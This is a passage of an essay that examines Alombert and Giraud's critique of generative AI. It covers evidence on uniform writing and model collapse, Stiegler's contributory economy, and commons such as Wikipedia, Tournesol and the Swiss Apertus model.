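Studies of people who write with AI address Alombert's concern more directly. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model and some without. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but these stories were more like one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews this experiment and several other studies. In one of them, Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI left the core content intact but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

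The story experiment has the same structure as Hardin's pasture. Each writer gains by using the tool, so nobody has a private reason to stop, even though the stories as a whole become less varied. Here Giraud's economics and Alombert's philosophy support each other well.

Signs of the same effect also appear outside the laboratory. Alombert wrote in 2025 that scientists who use ChatGPT begin to adopt its favourite words. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), examined more than 15 million abstracts and found a sudden rise in the use of words such as "delves". They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. A shared vocabulary is a loss of variety, but it doesn't show that the scientists had fewer new ideas.

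### When models train on their own output

Alombert's last step, in which machine-written text becomes training data, has a simple statistical basis. Suppose the model from the earlier example writes 20 sentences about old houses, and a new model learns only from these. The chance that "bees" appears in none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If that happens, the new model gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model in the chain can recover it.

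Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), the *Nature* article that Alombert cites. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the models became only slightly worse.

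Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), asked what happens if new machine text is added to the old data instead of replacing it. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten rounds it is ten times the original. If the data accumulate, the error after n rounds is at most

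1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + ... + 1/n²

times the original. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Experiments with small language models and image generators gave the same broad result.

The second arrangement is closer to the real internet, where old human writing remains when chatbots add new text. Developers can also filter what they collect. Companies can therefore manage the risk of collapse, which Alombert presents as more certain than it is. But preserving old human writing does not produce more of it. If people contribute less to public sites, as programmers did on Stack Overflow, models may keep working well while less of what people currently know is recorded.

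### Automated minds and vanishing bodies

The warning about an "automation of minds" applies the idea of proletarianisation to expression. In her 2025 article, Alombert contrasts Kant's motto for the Enlightenment, "dare to know", with "Osez l'IA" ("dare to use AI"), the name of a French government plan to spread AI in business. Kant mocked people who pay others to think for them, and she counts a ChatGPT subscription as such a payment. In 2026 she described a more extreme case, in which one AI system writes a request, another answers it and a third takes that answer as a new request, without anyone interpreting any of it.

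Her main evidence about the brain is the MIT study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to measure how strongly signals from different brain regions varied together while people wrote essays. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people who used ChatGPT could not correctly quote from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users' essays on a given topic were also more alike, which supports the weaker claim about uniformity.

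Alombert goes much further in her 2025 article, where she writes of "cerebral atrophy" and great difficulty in returning to normal brain activity. Atrophy is a loss of tissue, which scalp electrodes cannot detect. The evidence on what happens when people stop using ChatGPT comes from nine participants who wrote one essay unaided after using it in three earlier sessions. All the study's participants came from universities around Boston. The researchers asked journalists not to write of brain damage. In 2026, Alombert was more careful and acknowledged that the study might not be representative.

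The meaning of the "disappearance of the body" is less clear. It may refer to the hopes of transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits through technology. Alombert's 2025 article criticises them for claiming that people could save their consciousness on a server. She cites Nectome, an American start-up that promised to preserve customers' brains so that a computer could one day revive their memories. Nobody has moved a mind onto a server, so on this reading the warning is about an ambition and the view of human beings behind it. A more ordinary meaning would fit the rest of her work better, namely that a typed exchange with a chatbot has none of the accents, rhythms, slips of the tongue and silences that she says people hear when they talk to each other.

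## The proposed alternative and the book's reception

Alombert and Giraud end their essay by calling for digital systems run as commons, within Stiegler's economy of contribution. Such an economy would pay people for sharing knowledge as well as for holding a job. His model was free software, whose programmers improve a shared program, publish their changes and learn from everyone else's, often outside any job. Stiegler distinguished employment, which is activity for a wage under someone else's rules, from work, through which people gain and use knowledge. He expected automation to destroy much employment, which would let people spend more time on work if they still had an income.

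### An income with conditions

Stiegler proposed a contributory income, modelled on the French unemployment scheme for performing-arts workers, the *intermittents du spectacle*. A lighting technician who has 507 hours of paid work in twelve months (about fourteen and a half full-time weeks) qualifies for benefits on the days between contracts. They can use those days to rehearse, learn a new system or help a friend's company prepare a show. The theatres that later hire the technician benefit from this unpaid preparation.

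Stiegler wanted to extend the arrangement to other kinds of knowledge. Someone learning to restore old computers, for example, would receive an allowance for some months. To renew their right to it, they would take a short paid job in a project the community had recognised as useful, such as equipping a local school. A basic income, by contrast, goes to everyone without conditions. Stiegler saw the two as compatible, with the contributory income paid on top of the basic income.

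The condition makes the scheme easier to defend to taxpayers but harder to run. A technician can prove 507 hours of work with a payslip, but someone has to decide which projects count as useful, and whoever does would have a lot of power over people's lives. The French scheme is also expensive. In the early 2010s the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, put the scheme's annual deficit at about €1 billion for roughly 110,000 recipients, which contributions from the rest of the private sector covered.

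Stiegler chose Plaine Commune, an area of more than 400,000 people with high youth unemployment, to try out these ideas. The programme began in 2016 and was planned to last ten years. At a "contributory clinic" in Saint-Denis, parents, childcare staff and researchers studied together how screens affect very young children and looked for ways to reduce their use. In local schools, pupils redesigned parts of their towns in an open-source building game similar to Minecraft. These workshops were small, and the programme did not get as far as paying a contributory income to a group of residents whom researchers could compare with their neighbours, so the central economic proposal remains untested.

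### How an encyclopedia governs itself

Wikipedia and the video platform Tournesol are working examples of the digital half of the programme. Alombert calls them contributory technologies because their users supply judgements and are not merely customers. She also calls them "hermeneutic", meaning they leave room for interpretation and debate. The algorithms in such systems assist people's deliberation rather than replace it.

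Suppose the heating engineer from the forum adds a sentence about bleeding radiators to a Wikipedia article. The software publishes it at once and keeps a permanent public record of the change. Volunteers who watch the article or the list of recent changes then check it, while automated filters catch obvious vandalism. If another editor removes the sentence because it cites no source, the two can argue on the article's discussion page and ask others to join in. Administrators, whom the editors choose, can lock a page or block an account, but their opinions about an article's content carry no extra weight. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American charity, runs the servers and raises the money, and leaves the articles to the volunteers.

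ChatGPT users can rate an answer, ask for another, complain or leave, but they cannot see who decided what the model should do or help change those decisions. Wikipedia editors have more influence over their platform. In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation paused a planned test of machine-written summaries above some articles after editors objected strongly.

Alombert concedes that Wikipedia has many problems, and one of them bears directly on her argument. She values Wikipedia because its contributors' singular interpretations renew knowledge, but its rules forbid original research: editors may report only what reliable sources have already published, so a new theory has to succeed elsewhere first. Wikipedia is excellent evidence that strangers can maintain a shared resource, but weaker evidence that a commons produces the improbable ideas she fears AI will filter out.

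### How Tournesol ranks videos

Tournesol is an alternative to YouTube's recommendations, developed by a French-speaking association led by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang. Contributors see two videos side by side and move a slider towards the one they think should be recommended more widely. They can also compare the videos on other criteria, such as reliability, clarity and the importance of the subject.

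The software turns each person's comparisons into scores. If a contributor strongly prefers video A to video B, and slightly prefers B to C, then A gets a much higher score than B, and B a slightly higher one than C. The software then corrects for some people using the whole slider while others barely move it, gives less weight to accounts that might be fake, and combines everyone's scores into one for each video.

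The last step has to withstand manipulation. Suppose four contributors give a video 20, 25, 30 and 35, and a fifth, who wants to promote it, gives it 100. The mean is 42 and the median is 30. If the fifth person could enter 1,000, the mean would rise to 222, but the median would stay at 30. Tournesol uses a modified median, which limits how far any one person can move the result.

Tournesol thus replaces a measure of what keeps people watching with a measure of what they think is worth watching, and the two often differ. But a median of opinions is still a kind of average, so a strange new work that a few people love and most find baffling would do badly. The platform therefore addresses Alombert's complaint about attention better than her complaint about averaging.

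Tournesol also has only thousands of contributors, whereas YouTube has more than two billion users a month. Comparing videos takes effort, and the people willing to do it without pay are unlikely to represent the public.

In the 2026 conversation, Alombert and colleagues discuss several other examples. Pol.is shows participants short political statements to agree or disagree with, groups people who vote alike, and picks out statements that win support across opposing groups. Entourage and BipPop connect volunteers with isolated people nearby. Alombert has also helped develop a tool that transcribes online videos so that a researcher can search for a word and go straight to the moment when someone says it. She contrasts it with a chatbot that gives a ready-made answer without sources. Both use AI, but the search tool leaves the listening and interpreting to the researcher.

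### What belongs to the book

The most concrete proposal Alombert attributes to the book is a collective fund for contributory digital technology. Large generative AI companies would pay into it, and the money would go to good new content, contributory platforms and collaborative algorithms. She explains that paying each author separately would be complicated, so the fund could be common property, managed democratically.

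A fund is a sensible alternative to copyright settlements because it would pay for future knowledge instead of compensating each past contributor, and nobody can work out what a company owes for a single forum post. It could also be large, since a 1% levy would raise $100 million for every $10 billion of the companies' revenue, more than half of what the Wikimedia Foundation takes in each year.

Giraud's writing helps to explain why a commons might include companies and governments. In essays on the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, he described health as a global commons and pointed to the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded in 2003. It brings together laboratories, states and drug companies to develop treatments that the market neglects. With Sanofi, it developed an unpatented malaria drug that cost less than a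 dollar for an adult's treatment. A commons of this kind has paid staff and large donors, and relies only a little on volunteers.

Alombert also proposes recommendation by citizens, as on Tournesol, and the "unbundling" of social networks. These proposals often appear alongside the book's but come from a separate text, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives* (Alombert, 2024), which the Conseil national du numérique published on 28 March 2024, three weeks after the book. In it, she objects to plans to ban smartphones in some public places or ration people's daily data. She thinks governments should limit the platforms' power before they restrict what citizens do.

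Unbundling is a term from telecommunications, where regulators made former monopolies rent their lines to competitors. Unbundling social networks would force platforms to let other organisations supply some of their functions. A user could stay on TikTok or X, keep the same contacts, and have a newspaper, a library or Tournesol choose what appears on the screen. According to CNNum's press release of the same title (2024), many associations and researchers in France and Europe already supported the idea. Alombert reported in 2026 that a national consultation on news media and a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok had both taken up a related proposal, "algorithmic pluralism".

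The idea is technically feasible, since the social network Bluesky already lets users choose among feeds that other people have built. Unbundling would also help Tournesol with its main weakness by letting it reach people on the platforms they already use. But most users keep the default setting, and a platform that earns money from attention would have a strong incentive to make its own feed the default.

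### When others take from the commons

A commons can also be so useful that richer organisations profit from it. In *Communs numériques et souveraineté*, Masutti describes how this has happened to free software. Google built Android on Linux and many other free programs, then tied Android users to its own services. Volunteers and small companies had written much of the code but did not get a proportionate share of the revenue.

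Governments can do the same with better intentions. In 2018 the French state announced Tchap, a messaging service for public employees. It runs on Matrix, an open communication standard, and on server software from Element, a company that helps develop Matrix. The state paid Element for support, security and improvements to Tchap, but contracts of this kind do not cover maintenance of the shared software that Tchap relies on. Some state developers contributed code, often from their personal accounts. But Element had many similar customers, and it was left to pay for maintenance that none of them had agreed to fund.

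At the end of 2023 Element changed its licence, which had let anyone modify the software and keep the changes private. Those who modify it must now share their changes under the same terms or pay for an exemption. This is the same kind of rule as Törbel's limit on cows. Free access had worked as long as people behaved generously, and Element added an obligation when they did not.

Masutti does not discuss Alombert and Giraud's book. He supports the commons but objects to governments treating a community of contributors as a cheap supplier. He also criticises public funds that make communities compete for grants, because they favour groups that have time to write applications and are willing to work for little money. Both points apply to the fund that Alombert and Giraud propose. Its value would depend on who sat on its board and whether it paid for routine maintenance as well as more appealing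 new projects.

Masutti also cites the sociologist Sébastien Broca, who finds that digital commons have come to depend on money and labour from the dominant companies. A fund financed by AI companies would make this dependence official. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a company could not threaten to withdraw its share, but the fund would still grow and shrink with the industry it is meant to counterbalance.

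Wikipedia's recent experience shows why the question is urgent. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots, many of them collecting data for AI, accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. That October, the foundation's Marshall Miller reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. He attributed the fall to people getting answers directly from chatbots and search engines, often based on Wikipedia's content, and to younger people looking for information on video platforms.

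The 8% drop is small compared with the early decline in activity on Stack Overflow, but Wikipedia finds its future editors and donors among its readers. People who read its articles through a chatbot never see the "edit" button or the appeal for money. The foundation sells companies a fast, reliable feed of its content, which brought in about $3.4 million in 2023–24, less than 2% of its revenue of around $185 million. Companies pay for the convenience, since the content itself is free to copy.

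### Can a commons afford a model?

Volunteers can write an encyclopedia with ordinary computers, but training a language model takes thousands of specialised processors. Appeals to readers will not raise money on the scale that OpenAI does. The $110 billion it raised in February 2026 would fund the Wikimedia Foundation at its 2023–24 level for almost 600 years.

Public money can nevertheless pay for a useful model. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open"). They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Most companies that release "open" models publish only the model, but the Swiss institutions also published the training code and the means of reconstructing the data, so outsiders can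 study how they made it.

The larger version of Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, took about six million processor-hours to train. At an assumed commercial price of $2.50 an hour, that comes to

6,000,000 × $2.50 = $15 million,

or about 8% of the Wikimedia Foundation's yearly revenue. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of answering users' questions, so the real cost was considerably higher. Still, a country or a well-financed fund can afford it. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and the objection about cost remains sound for anyone who wants a commons to compete at the frontier.

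Alombert does not want that competition. She considers pursuing artificial general intelligence economically, ecologically and socially unsustainable, and prefers small, specialised models that run locally on controlled data and automate tasks people have collectively decided to automate. In the conversation, Lemoine said that a model with three to seven billion parameters can run on a personal computer, and Verdier argued that factories, farmers, lawyers and teachers have little need for a model that contains everything about everyone.

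One drawback of this strategy is that a society that built only small models for agreed tasks would probably have to wait for results like the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, or get them from someone else. The model that disproved the conjecture did something that mathematicians had failed to do for 80 years. This counts against Alombert's claim, made admittedly to provoke, that ChatGPT is not a real innovation because people could already write novels and recipes without it, whereas Wikipedia and Pol.is made new practices possible.

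Apertus also shows what public ownership alone can and cannot achieve. It has no private owner and excludes websites whose owners object, which answers much of the complaint about appropriation. But it still writes by predicting probable tokens, and its users do not set its rules. By Alombert's standard, it is a public and open technology but not yet a contributory one. To become one, it would need something like Wikipedia's discussion pages, where users could debate and change how the model is trained and how it behaves.

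### A modest reception

The essay has attracted some attention in French intellectual journals, but no large debate. Adrien Tallent, a doctoral student in philosophy, reviewed it in the November 2024 issue of *Esprit*, according to Cairn.info. Université Paris 8 lists a podcast episode about the book from 2024. The joint interview that Alombert and colleagues published in *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique* is dated 1 February 2026, almost two years after the book came out. Podcasts and interviews let authors explain their views, so they show interest more than agreement.

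In the June 2026 conversation, Verdier introduced the book as a work on the political economy of AI and placed it, with Alombert's other books, in the great French tradition of the philosophy of science and technology. He was speaking as a friendly fellow participant and did not assess the book's economics.

Lemoine's objection that Alombert treats AI as a poison from the start was about her 2025 book, *De la bêtise artificielle*, although he found its opening much more nuanced than its title. The objection applies equally to the tone of her essay with Giraud. Alombert replied that the technology is ambivalent but its present business model is "intrinsically toxic". She had already shown some of the nuance he found lacking in her March 2024 note, where she recalled the surprising moves with which the program AlphaGo beat the best Go players and granted that generated texts can feed human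 creativity.

Lemoine later asked whether AI could help people who lack the social codes employers expect, for instance when they write a CV. Alombert thought it could to some extent, especially for people who struggle with language or style. She added that reducing inequality and strengthening public services would probably do more. She also said that people who came to depend on a free service might one day have to pay for it.

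Verdier then offered an example that tests her reply to Lemoine. He said that many French students use AI actively, loading their course notes into a model and having it quiz them before an exam. Alombert agreed and said that teachers should encourage this. If the students do this with ordinary commercial chatbots, they are already getting some of the remedy from companies whose business model she calls toxic.
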